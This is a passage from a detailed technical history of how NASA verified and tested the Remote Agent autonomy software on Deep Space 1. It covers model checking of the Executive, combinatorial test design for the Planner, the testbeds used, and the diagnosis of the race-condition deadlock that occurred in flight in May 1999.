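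The researchers suggested the same fix that works for the mailbox, putting the comparison and the sleep in a critical section. If the signal comes before the comparison, the sums differ and the daemon repeats its loop. It then finds the broken property, because the database changed before the signal went out. Otherwise the signal comes when the daemon is asleep and wakes it. Rows 3 and 4 of the table can no longer both fall between rows 2 and 5. The database may still change just before the comparison, with the signal coming after it, but by then the daemon is asleep and the signal wakes it.

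A critical section holds up every other thread while it lasts. This one would have been short, because the thread only had to make one comparison and go to sleep.

On a working spacecraft, the daemon's error would often have caused only a delay. Any later change to the table or the database would have woken the daemon, and its next check would have found the camera off. The abort property fails only if no further event comes. In the flight deadlock, no further event could come because the thread that should have sent the next signal was also waiting.

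The counters also made the error harder to find by testing. Without them, the daemon would have lost any event that arrived during a check, and a few busy test runs would probably have shown the problem. The counters shortened the dangerous period to a few instructions. If that period lasted ten microseconds and further events arrived at random about once a second (both figures are invented), the daemon would miss about one in 100,000. Real events are less random, because one fault can change several things on a spacecraft within milliseconds. If a second event regularly followed the first at just the wrong interval, the daemon could miss it repeatedly.

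NASA met such a bug in ordinary flight software only weeks after the study ended. In July 1997 the Mars Pathfinder mission began to have unexplained computer resets and lost scientific data. According to Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, a high-priority process that managed the data bus sometimes had to wait for a low-priority weather process to finish. If an interrupt woke the communications process during that wait, the bus process could stay blocked for so long that a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that seems stuck, reset the system. An engineer had left a standard protection out of the bus process because that process ran often and had to be fast. Engineers judged afterwards that black-box testing, in which testers see only a program's inputs and outputs, could not have found the fault. Pathfinder had no Planner, so thread errors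 like Remote Agent's were not peculiar to artificial intelligence.

### Five errors, or four

The results of the spring's work were these:

| Error | Property violated |
|---|---|
| The daemon can interrupt a thread while it releases a lock | Release |
| The daemon can miss an event just before it goes to sleep | Abort |
| Two more flawed pieces of code | Abort (both) |
| A piece of code runs twice where once is enough | Neither |

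The last of these errors only wasted a little processor time. It violated neither property, so someone probably noticed it while reading the code or a trace.

Accounts of the study differ on how to classify the five errors. The abstracts of the 2001 journal article and the paper by Havelund and colleagues both refer to five concurrency errors. In the body of the Havelund paper, however, only four are concurrency errors "in the sense that they arise due to processes interleaving in unexpected ways". The oldest summary, the abstract of an April 1998 NASA technical report reprinted in Netlib's newsletter, gives five errors, "4 of which were important". All the detailed descriptions are consistent with five errors, four of them concurrency errors.

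The claim about testing also became stronger with time. In the 1998 abstract, the Remote Agent programmers' view is that the errors "would probably not have been located otherwise". By 2001 the word "probably" had been dropped. The programmers had some reason for their view, since they knew their code and their tests, and the two errors that Havelund and colleagues describe in detail do depend on very short gaps. But the earlier wording is safer, because nobody had one team test the code while another modelled it, and a careful reader of the code might have spotted some of the errors without either method.

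According to the programmers, one of the findings was a major design flaw. A design flaw is worse than a coding mistake because fixing it may mean changing how several parts of a program work together. The flaw was still unresolved in April 1998, almost a year after the study and six months before launch. The study was on the programme of a workshop in Paris, which Netlib's *SPIN98 Workshop* (1998) dates to 2 November 1998, nine days after launch.

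### Twelve weeks of modelling, twenty seconds of search

Havelund and colleagues give the effort and the size of the searches:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Building the model | About 12 person-weeks, over 6 calendar weeks |
| Checking it | About 1 week |
| States explored per model | Typically 3,000 to 200,000 |
| Memory per run | 2 to 7 megabytes |
| Time per run | 0.5 to 20 seconds |

People did nearly all of the work. The modelling took the equivalent of two people working full time for six weeks, at about 40 lines of PROMELA per person-week. The modellers spent part of that time understanding someone else's program, and Ron Keesing and Barney Pell of the Remote Agent team explained parts of the Executive to them. They spent the rest deciding what to leave out and rebuilding Lisp constructs in PROMELA, a much simpler language. Erann Gat, the developer of ESL, responded to the error reports.

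Writing the model by hand made the method laborious to repeat. Remote Agent's developers were working in a spiral, building a version, evaluating it and then building the next, and each new version could have made the model out of date. A test suite can run again on changed code with little extra work, but somebody would have had to compare the model with the new Lisp line by line. Havelund and colleagues concluded that they needed tools to automate both the translation and the abstraction. The first result was Java PathFinder, a translator that later helped diagnose the flight bug.

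### What the search left out

SPIN searched the model exhaustively, but the model had few threads and few spacecraft properties, so the search could miss faults that need more of either. For example, three threads can deadlock if each waits for a lock that the next one holds. This cannot happen in a model with two threads, so SPIN could correctly report that model free of deadlock even if the program could deadlock with three.

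The researchers kept the numbers of threads and properties low because the number of possible states grows rapidly with both. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that only one thread at a time can lock a spacecraft property. With two threads, each property has three possible owners (either thread or none), is achieved or not, and is true or not, which gives at most 12 combinations. Two properties have at most 144. If the two threads and the daemon each have 20 positions in their code, the model has at most 144 × 20³ states, or about 1.2 million. With four threads and four properties, the limit is 20⁴ × 20⁵, or 512 billion. Most of those states can never occur, and partial-order reduction removes many others. But checking all 512 billion would take more than a year and a half at 10,000 states a second, a rate that assumes the largest 1997 searches also took the longest.

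An informal abstraction can hide real errors, and it can also produce false ones if the model allows behaviour that the real program does not have. The 1997 model produced no false errors. Comparing the trace with the code would have exposed them, but a hidden error leaves no trace to examine. The study therefore gave good evidence that the Executive contained four serious faults and much weaker evidence that the modelled code contained no others.

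The check was also limited to the two properties the researchers had specified, so SPIN could report a thread that kept its lock or a warning that never came. They did not check whether the daemon started the right recovery, whether a thread had locked everything it depended on, or whether the plan runner waited for the right events. Most of those questions concerned code outside the model, in the Executive's upper layers or in the programs specific to Deep Space 1. For that code, and for the Planner, the project relied on testing.

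## 1998 to May 1999: testing the planner and the whole system on the ground

Bernard, Gamble and colleagues write in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report* that the Deep Space 1 team was less comfortable with the Planner than with any other part of Remote Agent. Nobody would read the Planner's plans before they ran, so the team had to rely on tests for confidence in it. The developers issued a new release every six to eight weeks, and the testers ran the Planner on the full set of cases each time.

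Testers of conventional flight software try to exercise every path through a program. In *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* (1999), Smith, Millar and colleagues considered this infeasible for autonomous software, which has to respond to a huge number of situations. They combined tests of selected scenarios with model-based validation.

### Two ways to fail

The Planner could fail by returning a wrong plan or by not returning one in time. When the Executive requested a plan, it gave a start time, typically one to four hours ahead, by which the Planner had to finish. Smith and colleagues call a search that runs out of time a failure to converge. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because the number of candidate plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The testers therefore wanted to show that the Planner converged for all the most likely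 inputs and for a high proportion of the others.

A plan is correct if it commands the spacecraft in line with the accepted requirements. The Planner's plans will be correct if the domain model implies the requirements, the Planner enforces the model, and the requirements are complete and right. Ideally, Smith and colleagues would have proved that the model implied the requirements, but they thought the question was almost certainly undecidable in general, meaning that no program could settle it for every model. Instead, they generated many plans and checked each one. Researchers later checked whether some particular models implied their requirements.

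### A program that checks plans

Each plan for the experiment had 50 to 80 tokens, and the model had more than 200 timing constraints, so the team could not check hundreds of plans by hand. It used two test oracles, programs that decide whether the output of a test is right. The first only recorded whether the Planner had returned a plan within the time limit.

The second oracle checked the plan itself against a small set of requirements. The planning team wrote the requirements in English, and spacecraft engineers reviewed them for accuracy and completeness. The team also expressed them in first-order logic, a notation for statements such as "for every x there is a y". The oracle used the logical versions to test each plan.

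It also tested each plan against the model's own constraints, which all have the same form: if token A is in the plan, then a token B is also in the plan and has the temporal relation R to A. Smith and colleagues write this as A → B ∧ R(A,B). Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, give the example of the engine schedule, in which every idle segment must come between two thrust segments without a gap. One half of that rule is:

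∀x (Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ meets(x, y)))

∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and x "meets" y if x ends exactly when y begins. The first half of the rule requires each idle segment to end exactly when a thrust segment begins, and the second half requires each idle segment to begin exactly when a thrust segment ends. Suppose a faulty plan has thrust from minute 0 to 60, idle from 60 to 90, and thrust again from 95. The second half holds and the first fails, so the tester knows to look at minute 90.

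Martin Feather of JPL built this checker on a database. It loaded the plan's tokens as entries and ran each constraint as a query. He first translated a few constraints into queries by hand to test the idea. Because the model kept changing, he then wrote a program that translated the whole constraint language automatically, so after most changes the testers only had to run it again. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

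Checking a plan is much easier than making one, because the checker only has to look up whether fixed tokens satisfy a condition, while the Planner has to search for tokens that do. The checker can therefore be a simpler program, but it can still be wrong. Real errors in plans were rare, so when the checker reported many, Feather took this as a sign that he had misunderstood the constraint language. To find errors that the checker missed, he put deliberate mistakes into good plans. He also compared the checker's results with the rationale that the Planner stored with each plan, which listed the constraints it had taken into account. The two had to agree on which constraints applied.

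Checking a plan against the model's constraints could reveal a fault in the Planner's search program. Only checking it against the engineers' requirements could reveal a wrong rule in the model, because the plan and the first check would both rely on that rule. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that those requirements may have been incomplete, or that the English versions the engineers approved may not have matched the logic.

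Smith also used the database to check the Planner's constraints. The constraint language was so limited that the modellers sometimes had to break one obvious rule into several constraints. The query language was richer, so Smith could write the original rule as a single query and check whether the constraints together had the intended effect.

The planning team also had the checker report which constraints each plan had exercised, as well as whether the plan passed. They did this because a plan without any thrust satisfies every rule about thrust, so its pass gives no evidence about those rules.

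### Choosing a few hundred cases

Smith and colleagues described the Planner's inputs with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the state of the camera switch, the number of pictures per asteroid, the length of a turn and the seed for the random choices in the search. Many parameters could take a very large number of values, so a test engineer chose a few for each, usually by intuition. These values still gave about 31 billion combinations, including some that the operating rules excluded.

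To limit the number of tests, the testers varied only the two mission profiles (lists of goals) that they expected to fly, a 12-hour one and a six-day one. They then used the all-pairs method, which tests every value of each parameter at least once with every value of every other parameter. Any bug that depends on only one or two of the chosen values will then appear in at least one test.

All-pairs cases differ in many values at once, so a tester often could not tell which value had caused a failure. The team therefore added a second set, all-values. It starts with a baseline case known to produce a valid plan, and every other case changes exactly one value from it.

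The table below shows both methods for three parameters, in this order: engine start-up time (10, 20 or 30 minutes), turn length (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and time until the next picture-taking window (45, 60 or 90 minutes). The values are invented.

| Case | All-pairs | All-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 5, 45 | 10, 5, 90 (baseline) |
| 2 | 10, 10, 60 | 20, 5, 90 |
| 3 | 10, 20, 90 | 30, 5, 90 |
| 4 | 20, 5, 60 | 10, 10, 90 |
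| 5 | 20, 10, 90 | 10, 20, 90 |
| 6 | 20, 20, 45 | 10, 5, 60 |
| 7 | 30, 5, 90 | 10, 5, 45 |
| 8 | 30, 10, 45 | |
| 9 | 30, 20, 60 | |

There are 27 possible combinations, but nine cases cover all the pairs and seven cover all the single values. If case 5 of the all-values set fails, the 20-minute turn caused the failure. If case 9 of the all-pairs set fails too, a tester can provisionally attribute that failure to the same turn and investigate further only if the case still fails after the fix, as the Remote Agent testers did.

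An all-values set has 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases, where vᵢ is the number of values of parameter i. For an all-pairs set, Smith and colleagues give a size proportional to (v/2) log₂ k, for k parameters with v values each. This cannot be a practical estimate, because any two parameters have v² pairs of values and each case covers only one of them, so an all-pairs set needs at least v² cases. With 20 parameters of ten values each, the formula gives 22, but the true minimum is at least 100.

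A square missing from the v would explain this, but the formula may be right as printed. Mathematicians have proved that for a fixed v, the size of the smallest possible set approaches (v/2) log₂ k as k grows. If so, the formula correctly describes how slowly the set grows as parameters are added, but not how it grows as each parameter gets more values. The extension to combinations of m values, (v/2) logₘ k, is certainly wrong because it gets smaller as m grows. A set that covers all triples also covers all pairs, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest all-pairs set.

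The operating rules divided the inputs into three groups, and the testers generated a separate set for each:

| Group | All-pairs | All-values |
|---|---|---|
| 12-hour profile | 24 | 23 |
| Six-day profile, new plan after a failure | 61 | 51 |
| Six-day profile, plan starting at the boundary on day 3 | 41 | 45 |
| Total | 126 | 119 |

Another 22 cases for the Planner's interfaces (its connections to other software) bring the total to 267. But Smith and colleagues refer to 289 cases, exactly 22 more, so someone may have counted the interface cases twice. Bernard and colleagues report 269 tests, which the team repeated for six releases.

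### What the cases found

Smith and colleagues count the Planner bugs by type and by the tests that found them:

| Type of bug | All-pairs only | All-values | Both sets together | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 12 | 20 | 32 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 5 | 37 | 42 | 9 |
| Interface | 3 | 25 | 28 | 24 |
| Search program | 5 | 22 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 104 | 129 | 64 |

"Other tests" covers the 22 interface cases and bugs that people found during development. The two systematic test sets found 88% of the bugs that led to a missing or wrong plan, but only half of the interface and search-program bugs.

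The 126 all-pairs cases would probably have found many of the 104 bugs credited in the table to the all-values set, because an all-pairs set also contains every individual value. Smith and colleagues write that all-pairs testing found only 20% more bugs than all-values testing alone, though by their own numbers it was 24%. The gain was much larger for missing plans (60%) than for wrong plans (14%). They suggest that a search often runs out of time because several constraints interact, and a single unusual value is less likely to cause that.

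The percentages are shares of the bugs found, and the total number of bugs is unknown. While integrating the software, the team happened to find a bug that both sets had missed. It depended on three quantities at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next window for navigation pictures, and the length of the turn from the engine's direction to the first asteroid.

The invented example shows why the pairs could miss it. Suppose the Planner fails whenever the start-up and the turn together take longer than the time until the window. Only one of the 27 combinations fails: a 30-minute start-up, a 20-minute turn and a 45-minute wait. Each pair of those values occurs together in the all-pairs set (in cases 6, 8 and 9), but always with a third value that leaves enough time, so all nine cases pass. Another all-pairs set of nine would have a one in three chance of containing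 the failing combination, because it would cover nine of the 27.

Testing every triple would not have been enough either, because none of the combinations would have failed if the engineer had chosen 60 minutes as the shortest wait. According to Smith and colleagues, an equation relating the three quantities would have identified the values worth testing, and intuition is likely to miss many such cases.

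### Ten cases a day

Running the tests took almost none of the testers' time. This is the effort for one release, in work-weeks:

| Activity | Work-weeks |
|---|---|
| Updating and debugging the cases and tools | 3.0 |
| Running the cases and the checkers | 0.1 |
| Reviewing the checkers' output | 1.5 |
| Filing bug reports | 0.5 |
| Confirming that earlier bugs were fixed | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.6 |

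The largest item came from changes the developers made. Every release changed the format of at least one of the Planner's inputs, sometimes without notice. If the testers did not adapt their tools correctly, the Planner received the wrong inputs, and a case could fail or pass for the wrong reason. Sometimes the testers noticed this only while analysing the results, and had to correct the tools and rerun the cases.

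New token parameters used only in the Planner's internal reasoning were made "private" and left out of the input files, which cut the number of disruptive parameter changes from 30 to 10. The testers also negotiated a stable way to have the Executive's code generate an initial state, so they no longer had to write the frequently changing file themselves.

An oracle could detect that a case had failed, but a person had to work out why. If 50 cases failed to produce a plan, there could be 50 bugs or one. When a plan was wrong, the analyst could examine it and the offending tokens that the oracle had identified. When there was no plan, the analyst had to read the trace of the search or compare it with the trace of a similar case that had worked. Smith and colleagues estimated that each release took eight to ten days of analysis for missing plans and two to three for wrong ones. These estimates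 are rather higher than their table allows.

This limited testing to about ten cases per working day. A faster computer would hardly have raised that limit, because the checker could process hundreds of plans overnight.

### From workstations to flight hardware

The test cases described so far covered only the Planner. To test all of Remote Agent, the team used several testbeds. Those that matched the spacecraft more closely were slower and less available. "Ready" is the date Remote Agent first ran on each testbed, and speed is relative to the flight processor.

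| Testbed | Processor | What Remote Agent was connected to | Speed | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | Workstation | The team's own simple simulators | 35 | August 1997 |
| Babybed (two) | PowerPC | The same | 7 | February 1998 |
| Radbed | Flight type | The same | 1 | April 1998 |
| Papabed | Flight type | The project's simulators, with the real flight software | 1 | November 1998 |
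| Hotbench | Flight type | Spare flight hardware and simulators | 1 | March 1999 |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight type | The same | 1 | April 1999 |

On the lower testbeds, the simulators could skip idle periods, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. From Papabed upwards this was impossible because the actual flight software had to run in real time. The more faithful testbeds were also hard to configure and in great demand from the rest of the project. On Hotbench the team could run only ten tests in four weeks.

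The testers therefore ran many scenarios on the Babybeds and Radbed and few on Papabed. On the Babybeds and Radbed, they used 54 planning cases, 110 cases in which Livingstone had to diagnose likely faults, and 20 scenarios that involved all the components. An automated tool ran them overnight, and the whole suite took about a week. On Papabed, they tested only the six faults or surprises that were most likely or would have had the most serious effects, and they found no new bugs.

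The team used Hotbench and the DS1 Testbed to run the expected scenarios and check that Remote Agent could not endanger the spacecraft. For instance, they had it run a script that used up memory, processor time and radio capacity. To guard against harmful commands, engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed records of the runs, and a program checked the commands against the operating rules.

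The developers trusted results from the lower testbeds because Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on every testbed, and only the realism of the replies improved. This reasoning holds well for the Planner, whose search hardly relied on real-time services. It holds less well for the Executive, because the order in which its threads ran depended on the machine and the operating system. During the preparations, the team also rebuilt the thread scheduler, which had relied on a frequent external wake-up call that broke the flight software's design rules. The new version used a less frequent call.

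Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed, enough for a little over six real-time runs of a two-day scenario. Events in each scenario also ran in a fixed order. Testing a thruster fault during a turn therefore took at least six hours, because the first turn came about six hours in.

In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, Muscettola puts the number of runs on Earth at about 3,000, a figure that also appears in McHale's report. The counts by Bernard and colleagues add up to roughly 3,400, but about 1,600 of those were planning cases on Unix workstations, in which the Executive did not run a plan. If Muscettola's figure includes them, only about half of the 3,000 runs could have revealed a fault between the Executive's threads.

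Testing took four half-time engineers six months, which is about 52 person-weeks. The 1997 study of part of the Executive had taken about 13.

### How many bugs?

The published bug counts differ widely:

| Source | Count | Period and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | Over 800 bugs | Six months, in a passage on the Babybeds and Radbed |
| Havelund and colleagues | 100 to 200 bugs | 18 months, on low-fidelity testbeds |
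| Bernard and colleagues | 580 problem reports | April 1997 to April 1999, all of Remote Agent |
| Smith and colleagues | 193 bugs | The Planner, by type |

The two figures differ partly because people counted different things. Nayak and colleagues mention that developers fixed a significant number of bugs during integration without filing a report, and the 800 may include those. The 580 reports include reminders and requests for changes as well as bugs. They cover the Planner (233), the Executive (100), Livingstone (85) and several supporting programs.

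Different definitions cannot fully explain why the figures disagree, since the first two are both for bugs found on the simpler testbeds. The count of 580 filed reports is the safest to use, because Bernard and colleagues break the reports down by component and by month. Their paper also repeats much of the passage by Nayak and colleagues but leaves out the figure of 800.

Two accounts classify the Planner's bugs differently. Smith and colleagues attribute 57 of their 193 bugs, about 30%, to the Planner's search program. Bernard and colleagues attribute less than 10% of the Planner's reports to the search program and about 45% to the domain model. The two groups must have drawn the lines between search program, model and interface in different places.

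### A six-day scenario in two days

Until March 1999 the team prepared for the 12-hour and six-day scenarios. The Deep Space 1 project then barred Remote Agent from switching off the camera, because it was worried about the effect on the camera's temperature. It also limited ion engine firing to about 12 hours, so that the spacecraft would stay on course for the asteroid encounter in July. The six-day scenario broke both conditions, since it switched the camera off three times and fired the engine for about four days.

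The team compressed the scenario into two days. To stop Remote Agent from switching off the camera, they kept the simulated stuck switch active throughout, so each plan would have to work around it. They removed five goals and changed the details and times of others but kept their order.

Smith and colleagues contradict themselves about what followed. In describing their test cases, they write that the new profiles fortunately exposed no new bugs, as there would have been little time to fix them. In discussing the gaps in their testing, they write that the shorter scenario increased backtracking and caused new convergence failures. Other accounts support the second statement. Nayak and colleagues report that problems found in 1999 led to 22 requests for changes to the Planner, and that in the vast majority of these cases the Planner was working as designed but ran out of time. The first statement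 may refer only to the final version of the two-day profile, which the team had by then redesigned to avoid trouble.

Lost slack had this effect because of the way the Planner searched. The six-day scenario had so much spare time that a badly placed activity seldom mattered. With only two days, an activity in the wrong gap could take up time that a later one needed. The Planner detected the conflict only when it reached the later activity, and it then undid its most recent choices first, even if they were unrelated to the conflict. If it had made ten unrelated choices with two options each since the bad one, it might try up to 1,024 combinations before getting back to the mistake.

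Nayak and colleagues give two more reasons for the late failures. The testers had assumed a turn would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The all-pairs cases were also chosen without considering the structure of the domain model, so they missed stressful combinations such as the one with three parameters.

### Eighty-eight start times

The team did not have time to rebuild the test suite around the new scenario, so they concentrated on the most important variation, the time at which a fault might force the Executive to request a new plan. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. They first designed the scenario so that, as far as they could tell, the Planner would always find a plan in time, and then tested whether it would.

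Most of the 172,800 cases are nearly the same, because a plan that starts a few seconds later usually contains the same tokens in the same order, with slightly different times. At some start times, however, the structure of the plan changes, for example when an activity no longer fits before the next picture window. People who knew the model identified 25 such boundary times by hand, then ran the Planner on 88 start times at, near and between them.

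They found two new bugs. The results also indicated that the Planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of all possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. The team did not fix this weakness but prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if the Planner failed in flight.

If the testers had picked 88 start times at random, they would have had about a 64% chance (0.995^88) of missing those 14 minutes. The method made good use of a small number of tests. The number 88 is about 2,000 times smaller than 172,800, which is a little more than three orders of magnitude, not more than four as Bernard and colleagues write.

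The 0.5% estimate assumes that the list of boundaries is complete. If the experts overlooked one, a failing stretch next to it could have gone untested. The list also applied only to one model and one scenario, so the team could not draw it up until both had stopped changing.

### Coverage without a measure

Smith and colleagues later wrote that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability". Testers of ordinary programs can count the lines or branches of code that a test suite has run. That count is of little use for a planner, because almost any problem runs the same search code, and the differences are in the rules and goals it works on. Smith's team knew of no coverage measure for planning systems, so they chose cases by an informal standard and probably ran more than necessary, to be safe.

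They propose three measures. One counts how many of the model's constraints the test plans exercise, which Feather's checker already reported for each plan. It would reveal any constraint that no test had exercised, but a set of plans could exercise every constraint without bringing the three fatal durations together. Another measure identifies goals that compete for the same resource. If two kinds of goal both use power, the testers would include a case with too many of the first kind, one with too many of the second, and one with too many of the two combined. The third measure, which Muscettola was pursuing, would choose plan start times by analysing the slack in the baseline plans, as the team had done by hand for the 88 cases.

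A coverage measure like this is useful only if test sets with higher coverage find more bugs, and Smith and colleagues point out that they may not. They suggest testing this by putting known faults into a planner and comparing how many each test set detects, but they had not done so.

They also worked out what it would cost to test the Planner on arbitrary goals, which future missions would need. Three goals of each type would take 140 parameters. Their estimates of the number of cases are:

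| Method | Three values each | Five values each |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | 175 | 337 |
| All-values | 884 | 1,700 |

The all-values set is now larger, because it grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At ten cases a day, 1,700 cases would take 34 working weeks for each release, while the 175 all-pairs cases would take three and a half. Many of the generated goal sets would also be impossible to achieve. Testers would have to identify these to avoid looking for bugs when the planner had correctly failed, but deciding whether an arbitrary set of goals is achievable is at least as hard as planning.

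### The change board

Throughout 1998, the team tested the software to find and fix bugs. From January 1999, every new problem went to a change control board of senior members of the Remote Agent project. Anyone proposing a fix had to show the board the exact lines of code that would change, and the board then voted. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project added its own board.

The Remote Agent board received 66 requests and rejected 18 of them, or 27%. It rejected ten of the first 46 but eight of the last 20, including six of the last ten.

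The bugs in the rejected requests were not necessarily harmless. A fix would have changed software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the testers would have had to repeat those tests to be as confident in the new version. On Hotbench that could take weeks. The board often preferred a well-tested program with a known fault to a corrected one with little testing, and it restricted the scenario or other inputs so that the fault would not come up.

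This works if people know what triggers a fault and can control it. The team could keep a troublesome combination of goals out of the mission profile, but it could not control the order in which the Executive's threads would run.

In the last weeks the team held two dress rehearsals, with Remote Agent running on Hotbench and sending its data to the mission control centre. The first covered several hours of the 12-hour scenario and was mainly practice in starting the software. The second covered all of the two-day scenario. The rehearsals revealed some shortcomings in the ground programs that displayed Remote Agent's data, and the team corrected them before the flight.

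## 17 to 21 May 1999: the flight, the deadlock and the second run

The Deep Space 1 project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May 1999, so that the team could try again if something went wrong. On 6 May, before Remote Agent was running, the spacecraft developed a fault, and its protection software put it into a safe state to wait for instructions. The flight team needed about a week to recover, which delayed the experiment and left less time to prepare for the July asteroid encounter. The project took back the third week to protect the encounter, so the experiment had only the week of 17 May.

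The original programme began with a 12-hour run. Engineers would have sent up a plan made on the ground, and the Executive and Livingstone would have carried it out without the onboard Planner or the ion engine. Bernard and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from direct commands at level 1 to onboard planning from goals at level 6. The team had planned to start at level 3, where the Executive runs a plan from the ground, and move up to level 6 once everyone was comfortable. With one week left, the project agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day one.

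Nayak and colleagues call the decision to skip the short run strong evidence that the project already trusted the software. It does show some confidence, since the project could have refused, but a project with too little time for both tests would also have chosen the more important one. Without the short run, the team could not watch the Executive run a plan in space before adding the Planner and the engine. Nobody can know whether the short run would have exposed the flight bug.

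### Monday: the Planner takes a different route

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry (the data a spacecraft sends about its own condition) confirmed that the two-day run had started. Marc Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that the run should end on Wednesday morning, with a brief second run later in the week.

The Planner began work on its first plan almost at once. Plans for the experiment took 50 to 90 minutes to make, and the team followed the search on a graph. It plotted the depth of the search, meaning the number of decisions in the current candidate plan, against the number of search nodes the Planner had visited. When the Planner never has to undo a decision, the search goes one level deeper with every node and the graph is a straight diagonal. If the graph keeps returning to the same depth while the node count rises,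 the Planner is backtracking and may run out of time.

The day before, the team had run what it believed was the same problem on Papabed, a ground testbed with the real flight software, and it had the graph from that run for comparison. In flight the line left the diagonal because the Planner was backtracking much more than it had on the ground, and the team was worried.

The plan was correct. The team later traced the difference to the navigation software's file of asteroid goals, which was not the same on the spacecraft as on Papabed. The Planner had therefore solved a slightly different problem from the one the team had rehearsed.

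Bernard and colleagues count this as a success because the Planner coped with a last-minute change in its goals. They admit that their own alarm resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomous software. They reply to those critics that although the combination of pictures was new, the tests had covered how the Planner handled each picture, and that confidence in complex behaviour can be built from confidence in its parts.

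The ground tests are a reason to doubt that argument. Some of the planning failures the team found in the last months before the experiment came from combinations of things that were harmless singly and in pairs, such as the engine start-up, turn and waiting time. In flight, the Planner handled one unrehearsed combination well, in a scenario the team had designed to avoid the known bad ones. The episode also exposed a weakness in the rehearsals, because an identical copy of the Planner on the ground could predict the flight only if its input files were identical too, and nobody had noticed that one was different.

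The rest of Monday went as planned. The team had arranged in advance for false sensor readings to simulate the stuck camera switch. The first plan failed, and the Planner produced another that allowed for the power the camera would use. The spacecraft then made long turns to photograph asteroids, during which it was out of contact with Earth. It then started its ion engine.

### Tuesday, 7 a.m.: the engine stays on

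At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, about 20 hours into the run, the engine should have stopped, but Remote Agent had not sent the command.

Telemetry quickly showed that Remote Agent was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The software sent a packet for each significant event, such as the start of a plan step, a change in Livingstone's diagnosis or a message between components. Its components also sent regular "heartbeat" messages to show that they were running. These were still arriving, so the program had not crashed. The Executive had not abandoned the plan, because it would then have put the spacecraft into standby and requested a new plan. A single missing command was also ruled out, because the later steps of the plan were not happening.

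The display built to show the plan's progress was less helpful because it could not handle missing packets. Each packet reported only what had changed, so the ground software needed all the earlier packets to interpret it. During the experiment, the display showed some of the plan's progress incorrectly. The plain list of messages, which marked each gap in the packet numbers, was more reliable. Public updates were even less accurate. About 2,000 people had signed up for automatic e-mails about events on board, but the program that wrote them could describe only the expected scenario.

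The spacecraft was healthy and in no immediate danger, because it was normal for its ion engine to be running. The RAX manager could stop Remote Agent if it detected something abnormal, but it did not. A program that is still running and sending heartbeats looks normal from the outside, even if one of its tasks has halted. People noticed the fault because they knew when the engine was supposed to stop.

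According to a JPL statement in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the team let the software keep running while they investigated. The Executive could still accept low-level commands from the ground, and the team used them to query its state. *Lisping at JPL*, a 2002 memoir by the programmer Ron Garret that *Very Remote Debugging* quotes, calls the onboard read-eval-print loop invaluable. Such a loop reads a line of code, runs it and returns the result, so a programmer can inspect a program without stopping it. A query and its reply took at least 13 minutes to travel to the spacecraft and back. If the team waited for each reply before sending the next query, they could have sent at most about 40 before they stopped Remote Agent by command at 4:10 p.m.

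(Bernard and colleagues' appendix has the run continuing until Wednesday evening. The Tuesday time is more credible, because JPL puts the length of the run at 29 hours, which is the time from 11:04 a.m. on Monday to 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday.)

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause. In its account of 7 June, JPL gave Remote Agent much of the credit, quoting Muscettola as saying that it provided "a list of possible reasons for the bug." He was probably referring to the telemetry and the Executive's answers, which were good evidence, but people made the diagnosis. Livingstone had models of switches, valves, thrusters and other hardware, but none of the Executive's threads.

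### Two threads, each waiting for the other

The fault was a missing critical section in the code that ran plans. Havelund and colleagues print the loop that contained it, with the names changed for confidentiality. This loop belongs to one thread, called A here, and involves two events. As in the 1997 daemon, each event has a counter that rises by one with every signal. Thread A repeats these steps:

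1. Compare the current count of event 1 with the remembered count.
2. If they are equal, sleep until the next event 1. If they differ, go on without sleeping.
3. Remember the current count.
4. Signal event 2, and go back to step 1.

The other thread, B, waits for event 2 and signals event 1. The two threads therefore take turns, each continuing when the other signals. Step 1 is meant to detect an event 1 signal that arrived while A was busy.

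In the following order of events, the exchange stops for good. The counts are invented.

| Order | Thread A | Thread B | Count of event 1 | Count A remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remembers the count and signals event 2 | | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | | Receives event 2 and does its part of the work | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Compares the counts and finds them equal, so its next step is to sleep | | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | | Signals event 1, but no thread is asleep to receive it | 6 | 5 |
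| 5 | | Goes to sleep until the next event 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Goes to sleep until the next event 1 | | 6 | 5 |

Thread A is now waiting for event 1, which only B can signal, and B is waiting for event 2, which only A can signal. Row 4 is the only step whose timing matters. If B had signalled before A's comparison, A would have found a 6 instead of the 5 it remembered and would not have gone to sleep. If B had signalled after A was asleep, the signal would have woken it. Every exchange between the threads involved this race, and Nayak and colleagues write that thousands of these races on the ground had never caused a deadlock.

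The 1997 daemon had the same gap between comparing and sleeping, but any later change to the lock table or the database would have woken it. In the plan-running code, event 1 had a single source, which would not signal again until A had replied, so no later event came to wake A. The counts still differed, at 6 and 5, but A compared them only when it was awake.

The code that flew set no time limit on the sleep. If A had woken by itself after a minute, it would have gone back to work, signalled event 2 and restarted the exchange, and the fault would have caused only a short delay.

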